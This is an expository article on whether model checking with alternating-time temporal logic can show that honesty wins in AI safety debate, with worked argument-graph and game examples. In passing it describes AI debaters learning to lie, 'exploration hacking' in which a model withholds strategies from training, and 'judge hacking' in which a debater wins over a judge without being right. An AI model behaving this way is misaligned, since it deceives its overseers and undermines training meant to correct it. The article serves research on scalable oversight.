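# Using alternating-time temporal logic to check whether honesty wins in AI debate

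## AI debate, argument graphs and model checking

AI safety via debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue about a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The proposal depends on the claim that the debater who defends the truth can win. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a language that can state formally that a player has a strategy that succeeds whatever the other players do. A program called a model checker can then decide whether such a claim holds in a given finite game. Asking whether a model checker could establish that honesty wins in an AI debate combines ideas from AI safety, argumentation theory and software verification.

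### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a problem with human feedback. If a person can do a task, an AI system can learn by imitation. If a person can't do the task but can recognise a good result, the system can learn from ratings. Neither works when an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, and then someone has to criticise the criticism. Debate lets this exchange run until it reaches something a person can judge. In its simplest form the game has five steps:

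1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The running example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

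This exchange covers only part of what is relevant to Alaska and Bali. The full reason for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints that is far too large to show to a person, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

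The judge's verdict is the only reward, and no step of the game measures truth directly. If a liar can beat every honest reply on some class of questions, training will teach the debaters to lie on those questions, and more effective training will make them better at it. A user may never see a debate, because the trained system can give its answer without one, so the honest side has to be able to win during training. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and they treat whether that holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

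They do have a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 when it sides with Alice. In a debate of two statements on a question q, Alice wins if she has a statement x that survives every reply y by Bob:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Longer debates add more alternations of "there is a move" and "for every reply". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class almost certainly includes far more problems than the judge could decide alone. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies H without error.

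Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to commit in advance to one wrong digit, and 74.4% without that rule. The players were search programs that only approximated best play, so these figures don't show who could have forced a win on any one image. They do suggest that whether honesty wins depends on the rules, the judge and the question, and that changing one rule can matter a lot.

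### Arguments that attack arguments

A debate in ordinary language is hard to analyse mathematically. Argumentation theory drastically simplifies it by ignoring the content of the arguments and keeping only which argument attacks which. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, developed a theory of this kind about when an argument is acceptable. An argumentation framework is a pair ⟨Args, Att⟩, where Args is a set of arguments and Att is a set of pairs (x, y), each meaning that x attacks y. One can draw it as a graph with an arrow for each attack.

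Suppose people are arguing about whether a truck may cross a bridge:

- a: The bridge can carry the truck.
- b: An inspection found a crack in one of its beams.
- c: Workers have since replaced that beam.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. So {c} defends a. Nothing attacks c, so it needs no defence.

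The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains every argument it defends. To compute it, begin with the arguments that have no attacker, add whatever those defend, and repeat until nothing new comes in. For the bridge the sets are:

∅ → {c} → {a, c} → {a, c}

The last step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {a, c}. If we add an argument d, that the repair records are forgeries, and d attacks c, the procedure starts from d, which defends b, and ends at {b, d}. The claim about the bridge is no longer accepted because of one added argument three attacks away from it. The standard is also cautious. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, the procedure has no unattacked argument to start from and accepts neither.

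The original three-argument chain can also be played as a game. A proponent opens with a, an opponent replies with b, the proponent replies with c, and the opponent has no reply. In a finite framework, an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can always leave the opponent without a reply. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) uses this correspondence to turn argument graphs into games that a model checker can take as input.

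The graph does not record whether arguments are true, which matters a great deal for a question about honesty. The arrows and the grounded extension are the same whether or not workers really replaced the beam. Supporters of an argument in that extension can defend it with the arguments available, some of which may be false.

### Exhaustive checking

Model checking began in 1981, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently published its founding papers. *Turing Lecture* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes it as an algorithm that determines whether an abstract model of a system satisfies a formal specification. The model consists of states and the moves between them. The specification is a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". If the model doesn't satisfy the formula, the checker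 produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the formula.

A typical property, from the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), is that an AI agent never accesses data in a state where it has not authenticated itself. For example, a model might have four states: logged out, logged in, reading a file, and reading a file after the session has expired. The checker explores every reachable state and finds a run that violates the property, in which the agent logs in, opens the file and waits until the session expires. If the designer changes the system so that an expired session closes the file, the bad state becomes unreachable and the property holds. Ordinary testing would have covered only the runs someone thought to try, whereas this result covers every run of the model, however long, though not anything the designer left out of the model.

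The file example concerns everything that might happen, whereas a debate calls for a property about what one player can bring about while another resists. ATL was designed to express such properties. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach for the Verification of Strategic Abilities in Multi-Agent Systems* (García de Blas García-Alcaide, 2025) illustrates its use with blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money among parties who may be hostile. Nam and Kil showed that ATL model checking could detect the flaw that let an attacker withdraw repeatedly from a fund called the DAO and take about $50 million.

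In the bridge example, one would check whether the proponent can force a state in which the opponent has no reply. With three arguments the proponent can, and the useful output is the strategy of answering b with c. The proponent can no longer do so once d is added, because the opponent can answer c with d.

### Three meanings of "honesty wins"

The question can now be put exactly. Take a finite model of a debate protocol, the rules of an AI debate. Its states record what the debaters have said so far, its moves are the statements that the rules allow, and a judging rule marks each finished debate as a win for one side. Fix a question whose correct answer the modeller knows. Can the debater on the side of the truth force a win? In ATL this becomes ⟨⟨honest⟩⟩F win, where "honest" is that debater's name in the model and F means "eventually". A yes could support any of three claims, and they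 are easy to run together:

1. The debater who defends the true answer has some winning strategy in the model.
2. Honest play is itself a winning strategy in the model.
3. A trained AI system will play honestly when it debates.

The plain ATL formula expresses only that a player has some winning strategy, which may be dishonest even if the formula calls the player "honest". In the bridge example, suppose that the bridge is safe, and that the cracked beam was never replaced but is decorative and carries no weight. The proponent can now answer b with either the lie about the repair or the truth about the decorative beam. Suppose also that the opponent has a misleading but effective reply to the truth and no reply to the lie. A model checker will correctly report that the defender of the true claim has a winning strategy, but that strategy is to lie, and a debater who makes only true statements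 loses.

Theoretical work on debate usually aims at the stronger claim that honest play is a winning strategy. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove two such properties of a new protocol in which Alice defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims and Bob challenges her. Completeness means that if the claim is correct, Alice can always win by breaking it down honestly and correctly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by honestly following the protocol, whatever Alice does.

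Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier protocol called prover-estimator debate, whose soundness guarantee is that for any dishonest strategy Alice picks, Bob has some strategy that beats it, though his may depend on hers in complicated ways. This doesn't imply that Bob has a single strategy that beats every dishonest one, just as every hand in rock-paper-scissors can be beaten but no hand beats them all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which introduced the earlier protocol, counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads to correct answers on almost all questions. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. These are all reasonable definitions of honesty winning, but they are different properties, so anyone writing a formula has to choose which one to express.

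Whether a trained system will play the honest strategy depends on its training as well as on the game. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline the argument a developer would have to make before relying on a system trained by debate. One of its claims is that the system makes few mistakes in an approximate equilibrium of the debate game. Another is that training has reached such an equilibrium. Model checking might help establish the first claim, but it can do little to establish the second. That claim could fail because of what Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them.

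Irving and colleagues worried about a more mundane failure, in which two debaters both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first one that goes back to lying. In OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the method, *AI safety via debate*, Amodei and Irving wrote that debate was not guaranteed to arrive at optimal play or correct statements.

Checking the rules of a debate cannot show how trained debaters will behave, but experiments with language models now provide some evidence. *debate with self play best of n optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments that imitate debate training by generating several candidate outputs and keeping the one that scores best. Choosing among ten candidates raised accuracy by 20 to 40%. In some cases it also led to judge hacking, in which a debater wins the judge over without being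 right. Longer debates were more resistant to judge hacking.

### What researchers have published

Jha and colleagues used ATL to check debates represented as argumentation frameworks. They generated random graphs, picked an argument in each, and used a general-purpose model checker to determine whether the proponent could defend it. The results matched those of a specialised argumentation solver. Their model has an abstract proponent and opponent, but no fallible judge, no training and no distinction between true and false arguments.

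As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an ATL check of an AI-safety debate protocol. Research on negotiation between language-model agents has a similar gap. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes formal verification as well established for classical systems of interacting agents, but reports no known work that uses it to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. The paper's own software inspects messages as they arrive and is not designed to cover every possible state.

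Some of the groundwork exists in papers that use different terms. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that a two-player zero-sum game can be viewed as a debate about who wins it. Model checkers handle games of this form most easily, but the paper also notes that few problems come in that form by default. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (2023) writes dialogue games as programs in which a proponent and an opponent run in parallel and add arguments to a shared store. In its example, they argue over whether a vaccine is safe.

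Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who may use exponentially many. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves their main protocol correct in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. This is the closest machine-checked result about a debate protocol designed for AI safety. The proof addresses honest play directly, since it defines the honest players explicitly and establishes completeness and soundness for them. It also holds for the protocol in general, whereas a model checker would examine one finite instance at a time. However, someone had to find the proof and write it out, while a model checker needs only the model and the formula, and can show how the liar wins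 when the formula fails.

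## How the logic says that a player can win, and how the check runs

To check whether Alice can win a debate, we need a mathematical description of the game, a formula that is true exactly when she has a winning strategy, and an algorithm that decides whether the formula is true. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman's *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), which sets out ATL, provides all three. The algorithm is simple enough to run by hand on a small debate.

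### Game structures

ATL formulas describe concurrent game structures. Such a structure consists of:

- a number of players
- a finite set of states
- a set of propositions, such as "win"
- a labelling, which lists the propositions that are true in each state
- for each player and each state, one or more available moves
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of moves, one move per player

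All players move at the same time, and their moves together determine the next state. Play formally goes on forever, so the modeller represents a finished debate by a state whose only move leads back to itself.

Most debates are simpler than this, because the debaters take turns. A structure is turn-based if no state gives more than one player a real choice. One can draw such a structure as a graph in which each state belongs to the player whose turn it is and each arrow is one of that player's moves. A debate in which both sides submit their opening answers at the same time is not turn-based at that step.

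Simultaneous moves can leave both players without a strategy that guarantees their goal. In an example adapted from Alur and colleagues, Alice and Bob each secretly pick 1 or 2, and the proposition p becomes true if the numbers match. Alice can't force p because Bob may pick the other number, and Bob can't prevent p because Alice may pick the same one. In a turn-based structure, either Alice can force a goal or Bob can prevent it, a property game theorists call determinacy. So if the check finds that Alice can't force a win in a turn-based debate, it also follows that Bob has a strategy to stop her.

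Here is a turn-based version of the bridge debate with eight states. Alice claims that the bridge can carry the truck, and Bob disputes it.

| State | Who moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | Alice | cite the inspection report → s1; offer only her word → s2 |
| s1 | Bob | point out the cracked beam → s3; complain that the report is old → s4 |
| s2 | Bob | point out the cracked beam → s3; ask for evidence → s5 |
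| s3 | Alice | show the repair record → win; deny the crack → lose |
| s4 | Alice | cite the report again → s1; bring up the cracked beam herself → s3 |
| s5 | Alice | admit that she has no evidence → lose |
| win | nobody | stay |
| lose | nobody | stay |

### Formulas

The simplest ATL formulas are propositions such as "win". Larger ones combine formulas with "not" and "or", or put a set of players A in double brackets in front of a temporal operator:

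- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ: the players in A can ensure that φ holds in the next state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ: they can ensure that φ holds now and in every later state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ U ψ: they can ensure that ψ holds at some point and that φ holds in every state until then.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, with F for "eventually", is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ true U φ.

The exact meaning of "can ensure" depends on the definition of a strategy. A strategy for a player is a function that assigns a move to every possible history, meaning every finite sequence of states that play might have gone through. Once the players in A have fixed their strategies, the remaining players can still steer the game in different directions, so many plays remain possible. The definition is then:

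The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true in state q if the players in A have strategies such that every play that starts in q and follows them reaches a state where φ holds.

So "there is" applies to A's strategies, and "every" applies to whatever the other players do. Alice's strategy may react to Bob's moves, but the same strategy has to work whatever moves he makes.

State s2 shows why the second half matters. ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F win is false there, because Bob can ask for evidence that Alice doesn't have. But ⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩F win is true, because the two could cooperate, with Bob bringing up the beam and Alice showing the repair record. The formula means only that some play reaches a win when the brackets contain every player, and that every play does when they are empty. Older branching-time logics can express only these two cases, neither of which describes one player trying to win against another.

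Formulas can also be nested. Alur and colleagues use the example of a train and a controller who operates a gate at a railway crossing. One requirement is that whenever the train is outside the gate without permission to enter, the controller can keep it out:

⟨⟨⟩⟩G ((outside ∧ ¬permission) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside)

The outer part covers every situation that could arise, and the inner part is about what the controller can do from there.

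### Working backwards from a win

The algorithm starts from the states where Alice has already won and works backwards. Its basic operation is Pre(A, S), the set of states from which the players in A can force the very next state to be in S. In a turn-based game, a state belongs to Pre(A, S) in two cases:

- A player in A moves there, and at least one move leads into S.
- Another player moves there, and all moves lead into S.

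To find the states where ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F win is true, the checker proceeds as follows:

1. Let S be the set of states labelled "win".
2. Compute Pre(Alice, S) and add its states to S.
3. Repeat step 2 until S stops growing.

On the bridge debate this gives:

| Round | New states | S after the round |
|---|---|---|
| start | win | {win} |
| 1 | s3 | {win, s3} |
| 2 | s4 | {win, s3, s4} |
| 3 | s1 | {win, s3, s4, s1} |
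| 4 | s0 | {win, s3, s4, s1, s0} |
| 5 | none | {win, s3, s4, s1, s0} |

In round 1, the check adds s3 to S because Alice can show the repair record and win at once. In round 2, it adds s4 because Alice can move to s3. It can't add s1 yet, because Bob chooses the move at s1 and could choose s4, which was not in S when the round began. By round 3, both of Bob's moves from s1 lead into S, so the check adds s1. It then adds s0 because Alice can open with the report. It never adds s2, because Bob can always move from there to s5. The formula is therefore true at s0, so Alice can win the debate from the start.

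The rounds also give Alice a winning strategy. In each of her states, she picks a move to a state that joined S in an earlier round. She cites the report in s0, brings up the beam in s4 and shows the repair record in s3. If she only made sure to stay inside S, she could cite the report again in s4 and return to s1. Bob could then repeat his complaint, and the two could repeat these moves forever. Moving to a state from an earlier round each time prevents this and, here, guarantees a win within four moves.

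The remaining states, s2, s5 and lose, give Bob's strategy. In these states, Alice has no move into S, and whenever it is Bob's turn, he has a move that avoids S. If Alice opens with a claim but no evidence, Bob asks for evidence and she can never win.

For "always" formulas, the checker removes states from a set instead of adding them. To check ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩G ¬win, it starts with every state except win and repeatedly removes the states from which Bob can't keep the next state inside the set. It removes s3, s4, s1 and s0, in that order, and ends with {s2, s5, lose}, which are exactly the states where Alice can't force a win. For a nested formula, the checker evaluates the innermost part first, marks the states where that part is true, and treats the mark as a new proposition.

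The same procedure works for teams and for simultaneous moves. In *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga (2015) applies it to a twelve-state game in which three workers operate a cargo rocket. Workers 1 and 3 together can get the cargo to Paris from all twelve states, but workers 1 and 2, neither of whom can refuel the rocket, can do so from only eight.

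### What the check costs

Alur and colleagues prove that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to m · ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the game (thirteen in the bridge debate) and ℓ is the length of the formula. Recomputing Pre from scratch in every round would take longer, but the checker can avoid this by counting, for each of Bob's states, how many of his moves still lead outside S. Whenever a state joins S, the checker lowers the counters of Bob's states that lead to it, and one of Bob's states joins S when its counter reaches zero. The checker then processes each transition only once.

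This is a very good result, but m can be enormous. People rarely list the states of a game. They write a short program with variables, and the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the state records which of 30 possible statements the debaters have made, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Jamroga reports that checking ATL is EXPTIME-complete for games described in such compact languages, which means the worst cases need time exponential in the length of the description.

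Rules without a turn limit can also let a player block an opponent by stalling forever. In the railway example, the train can't force its way through the gate because the controller can postpone every request forever. Alur and colleagues handle this with fairness constraints, which exclude plays where a player has a certain move available again and again but never makes it. With a suitable constraint on the controller, the train can force its way in. The most general version of these constraints raises the complexity of the check from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete. A debate with a fixed number of turns doesn't need them, since nobody can stall forever.

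### Why memory does not help

The definition of ATL lets strategies depend on the whole history, but the strategy found in the bridge debate depends only on the current state. In general, whenever Alice has a winning strategy, she also has one that needs no memory. This is because from any state in the final set S, she has a move that brings her closer to winning, however the play got there, and from any state outside S, Bob can keep the play out of S whatever she remembers.

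The argument depends on the goal being simple. Suppose Alice must cite both a report and a witness, and each citation returns her to the same state. Without memory, her strategy picks the same citation every time, so she never makes the other one. The goal "eventually cite the report and eventually cite the witness" puts two temporal operators behind one pair of brackets, which basic ATL doesn't allow, so it belongs to a larger logic called ATL*. Memory matters in ATL*, and checking takes much more computation. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, or doubly exponential in the worst case. Jamroga gives a lower complexity, PSPACE-complete, for ATL* with players who have no memory.

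The modeller can avoid ATL* here by adding to each state a note of what Alice has already cited. The goal is then to reach a state with both notes, and plain ATL is enough. If the judge penalises contradictions, the state must likewise include any earlier statements the judge might compare. Storing this history in the states makes the game bigger.

### Strategy logic

In ATL the brackets ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ combine "there are strategies for A" with "for every resulting play", and one can't separate the two or give a strategy a name. Strategy logic removes this restriction. Jamroga traces it to a version by Chatterjee and colleagues for two players who take turns, which later work extended to any number of players moving at once. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2016), in *Reasoning about Strategies*, describe it as treating strategies as objects that formulas can quantify over. Writing (Alice, x) for "Alice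 plays strategy x", the ATL formula ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F win becomes:

∃x ∀y (Alice, x)(Bob, y) F win

One can now reverse the order of the quantifiers:

∀y ∃x (Alice, x)(Bob, y) F win

This is true if, for every strategy of Bob's, Alice has a strategy that beats it, possibly a different one each time. In the number-matching game, with the goal p in place of "win", the reversed formula is true and the original is false. Alice has a strategy that picks the same number as Bob, whichever he picks, but no single strategy of hers matches both of his options. The soundness guarantee of prover-estimator debate has this weaker form, with the roles exchanged. In a turn-based game where both players see everything, determinacy makes the two formulas equivalent. The two guarantees can differ only in a model that includes something more, such as simultaneous moves, hidden information or limits on computation.

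Strategy logic can also express that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, which ATL can't, because the formula has to compare several plays that share a strategy:

∃x ∃y [ (∃x′ (Alice, x′)(Bob, y) F win → (Alice, x)(Bob, y) F win) ∧ (∃y′ (Alice, x)(Bob, y′) G ¬win → (Alice, x)(Bob, y) G ¬win) ]

The first half means that if Alice could beat y by switching to another strategy, she already beats it with x. The second half is the same condition for Bob, who aims to stop her from winning.

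The two logics also treat nested formulas differently. In ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩G ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F p, Alice first commits to a strategy, but ATL drops that commitment when it evaluates ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F p, so Bob must be able to reach p against anything she might do. In strategy logic, Alice keeps playing her strategy until the formula assigns her a new one.

This extra power makes checking much harder. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011), an earlier paper with the same main title, proves that checking the full logic is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials (2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and so on) bounds the running time. This growth comes from the formula, and for any fixed formula the time is polynomial in the size of the game. The paper also identifies a fragment called one-goal strategy logic, in which each temporal goal has its own quantifiers and its own assignment of strategies to all the players.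 Both orders of ∃x and ∀y fit this fragment, and checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*. The equilibrium formula doesn't fit, because it uses x and y in several goals at once.

### Players who cannot see everything

So far Alice has always known the exact state of the game. Real debaters may not know what the judge already believes or what evidence the opponent is holding back. If the model contains such hidden facts, standard ATL can give absurd answers.

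Jamroga illustrates this with a robber in front of a vault. A guard has set the code to 0 or 1, and a wrong guess sets off the alarm. According to standard ATL, the robber can open the vault with the strategy "enter 0 if the code is 0, and enter 1 if it is 1". This is a valid function from states to moves, but the robber can't carry it out without knowing the code. A debater who doesn't know what the judge trusts has the same problem if her winning strategy is to appeal to experts when the judge trusts experts, and to eyewitnesses otherwise.

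The remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which make the same move in all states that the player can't tell apart. Writing q ∼ q′ when Alice can't distinguish q from q′, a strategy s without memory is uniform if:

q ∼ q′ implies s(q) = s(q′)

For a player with memory, the condition applies to histories. Two histories look the same to her if they have the same length and she can't tell their states apart at any step. Under a uniform strategy, she must make the same move after both.

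The ability to win can be defined objectively or subjectively. Objective ability requires only a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state, while subjective ability requires one that succeeds from every state the player considers possible. In another of Jamroga's examples, a man wants to shoot a rubber duck that is in either the left or the right of two cells, but he doesn't know which. If the duck is on the left, he has the objective ability to hit it, because the uniform strategy "shoot left" will work. He lacks the subjective ability, because the same strategy would miss if the duck were on the right. By the objective standard, a debater who could win only by a lucky guess about the judge would count as able to win.

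Memory now makes a difference. The man can also look into the cells, after which he is back in front of them. If he remembers what he saw, he can look and then shoot the right way. Without memory he can't use what he saw, and he must shoot left every time, shoot right every time or keep looking forever. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, list the cost of checking ATL for the four combinations:

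| What players see | What they remember | Cost of checking ATL |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | nothing | polynomial time |
| the whole state | the whole history | polynomial time |
| part of the state | nothing | Δ₂P |
| part of the state | the whole history | undecidable |

Δ₂P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Researchers generally believe that the hardest problems in this class take exponential time in practice.

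#### Why working backwards fails

The backward algorithm is correct only if Alice can force a win exactly when she has already won or can move to a state from which she can force a win. This condition fails in the duck example. Immediately after looking, the man without memory knows where the duck is, and from there "always shoot left" may be certain to work. So he can reach a state from which he can succeed. But no single strategy lets him look the first time he stands in front of the cells and shoot the second time, because without memory he can't tell the two situations apart. The backward algorithm would therefore wrongly add the starting state to S.

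The checker has to consider whole strategies instead. In the method Arias and colleagues describe, it guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the moves that strategy doesn't make, and checks whether every remaining play reaches the goal. Each check is fast, but there may be a huge number of strategies. With 40 distinguishable situations and two moves in each, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

Jamroga proves that this difficulty is unavoidable in general (unless P = NP), using a construction that is itself a small debate. Take a logical formula made of clauses, such as:

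(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃)

A refuter picks a clause, and a verifier picks one part of it to defend, say ¬x₃. She then declares the variable true or false, and wins if that makes the part true. When she declares, she knows the variable but not the clause, so a uniform strategy gives each variable the same value in every clause. She therefore has a winning strategy exactly when some assignment of values satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether one exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. If she could see the clause, she could always win by calling the same variable true in one clause and false in another.

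#### Where undecidability comes from

Undecidability is a much stronger obstacle than a long running time, because no algorithm can give the right answer in all cases. Alur and colleagues announced the undecidability result for players with partial information and perfect recall, citing unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea later published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

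The proof translates any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game in which players 1 and 2 form a team against player 3. Player 3's choices create branches, which together represent the cells of the machine's tape. Player 1 can't tell certain neighbouring branches apart, so it has to make the same move in both. Player 2 is constrained in the same way for other neighbouring branches. These constraints link the cells into a chain and force the team to simulate the machine correctly. The team can avoid an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

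The proof needs two teammates who see different things. For a single player with partial information and perfect recall, Alur and colleagues show that the problem is decidable and EXPTIME-complete. The debate formula ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F win falls under this case because it names only one player. The difficulty would arise for a formula that puts Alice on a team with someone who sees different evidence, such as a judge.

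Even then, some cases remain decidable. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) proves this for games with hierarchical observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below. A debater who sees everything the judge sees would fit this pattern. A turn limit also removes the undecidability, because it leaves only finitely many histories and so finitely many strategies to try. The remaining difficulty is the computing time needed to try them.

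### Winning with a given probability

Plain ATL treats a strategy that wins 99% of the time in the same way as one that always loses, because neither wins in every play. Probabilistic ATL adds a threshold to the brackets. As *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) defines it, the players in the brackets must have a strategy that achieves the goal with a probability that meets the threshold. For example:

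⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩^{≥0.9} F win

This is true if Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least 0.9 whatever Bob does. The game now needs random transitions, and a strategy may also choose its moves at random.

In the bridge debate, suppose that the judge accepts the repair record only 90% of the time, and sides with Alice 30% of the time when she admits to having no evidence. Instead of a set of winning states, the checker computes a value for each state, which is Alice's chance of winning if both sides play as well as possible. In Alice's states it takes the highest value she can move to, in Bob's the lowest he can move to, and at random steps the average:

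- s3: 0.9
- s5: 0.3
- s4: 0.9, because Alice can move to s3
- s1: 0.9, because both of Bob's moves lead to states worth 0.9
- s2: 0.3, because Bob asks for evidence
- s0: 0.9, because Alice opens with the report

The formula is true at s0 with a threshold of 0.9 and false with a threshold of 0.95.

Thresholds need care when players move simultaneously. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) gives a game that a player can win with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1. A debate can have this property too. Suppose Alice has one strong argument and Bob has one objection, which he can use only once. In each round Alice either presents the argument or waits, and Bob either raises the objection or waits:

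- If both wait, they play another round.
- If only one of them acts, Alice wins, because either her argument meets no objection or Bob has wasted his.
- If both act at once, Alice loses.

If Alice presents her argument with probability 1% in each round, she wins with probability at least 99%. Bob's objection coincides with her argument at most 1% of the time, and if he waits forever, she eventually presents it and wins. She can bring her chance of winning as close to 100% as she likes by presenting it with a lower probability in each round. But she can't reach 100%, because if she never presents it, Bob can wait forever, and if she might present it in some round, Bob might object in that round. So ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩^{≥p} F win is true for every p below 1 and false for p = 1.

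*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when information is hidden and players can act only on what they observe, checking probabilistic ATL is undecidable if their strategies can use unlimited memory. The paper instead defines the problem with a fixed bound on how much the players can remember.

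## From an argument graph to a game a model checker can read

Building the eight-state bridge debate required choosing every state and move by hand. Jha and colleagues give a procedure that builds a game from any finite argumentation framework. They also express three standards for defending an argument as formulas that a model checker can evaluate on the game.

### Dispute trees

The paper's running example has seven arguments, a to g, without any content. Here is one way to fill them in:

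- a: The toll clerk tells the truth.
- b: The toll clerk always lies, because he says so himself.
- c: The bridge can carry the truck.
- d: An inspection report describes a cracked beam.
- e: The report is genuine, but it describes an older bridge on the same site.
- f: The report is a forgery.
- g: The inspector confirms that he wrote the report.

| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| a | b |
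| b | a and b |
| c | nothing |
| d | c |
| e | d and f |
| f | d and e |
| g | f |

Argument b attacks itself because, if the clerk always lies, his admission is a lie too.

The paper's printed list of attacks omits the one from e to d. This must be a slip, since the paper's own trees and extensions depend on that attack. Jha and colleagues report the grounded extension as {c, e, g}, which is correct if e attacks d. Without that attack, the only reply to d is f, which g refutes, so the grounded extension would be {d, e, g}.

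A dispute tree shows every exchange that can follow from one argument. The proponent puts forward the argument at the root. Below each argument come all the arguments that attack it, and the two players alternate from level to level. With P for the proponent and O for the opponent, the tree for c is:

```
P: c
└─ O: d
   ├─ P: e
   │  └─ O: f
   │     ├─ P: g   (nothing attacks g)
   │     └─ P: e   (continues as from e above)
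   └─ P: f
      ├─ O: g      (nothing attacks g)
      └─ O: e
         └─ P: f   (continues as from f above)
```

The tree is infinite because e and f attack each other, so the players can go back and forth between them forever.

A strategy for the proponent picks one reply to each argument of the opponent's. Applying it to the tree removes the proponent's other replies but leaves all the opponent's attacks in place. For c there are three strategies:

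- σ₁: answer d with e, and answer f with e again.
- σ₂: answer d with f, and answer e with f again.
- σ₃: answer d with e, and answer f with g.

With σ₁, the proponent can always reply, but only by repeating that the report is genuine. With σ₂, the proponent calls the report a forgery, the opponent cites the inspector, and the proponent has no reply. With σ₃, the proponent cites the inspector, and the exchange ends.

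"Dispute tree" has two meanings in the literature. Jha and colleagues, following Modgil and Caminada's *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, use it for a tree that includes all the replies available to both players. Dung, Kowalski and Toni (2005), in *Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation*, use it for a tree that contains exactly one reply to each of the opponent's arguments, which makes the tree already a strategy that answers every attack.

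### Turning the tree into a transition system

A model checker needs a finite set of states, so Jha and colleagues fold the tree into an interpreted system. This is a kind of transition system in which each player has a local state, and the state of the whole game is the combination of the local states. The system for a debate has three players, one of which does nothing except keep the record:

- The proponent's local state is the argument that the proponent played most recently.
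- The opponent's local state is the same for the opponent, or "empty" if the opponent hasn't spoken yet.
- The environment's local state records whose turn it is, the last argument, and the set of attacks seen so far.

A debate about c starts in this state:

(c, empty, (Opp, c, ∅))

The proponent has played c, the opponent has played nothing, it is the opponent's turn, the last argument is c, and there have been no attacks.

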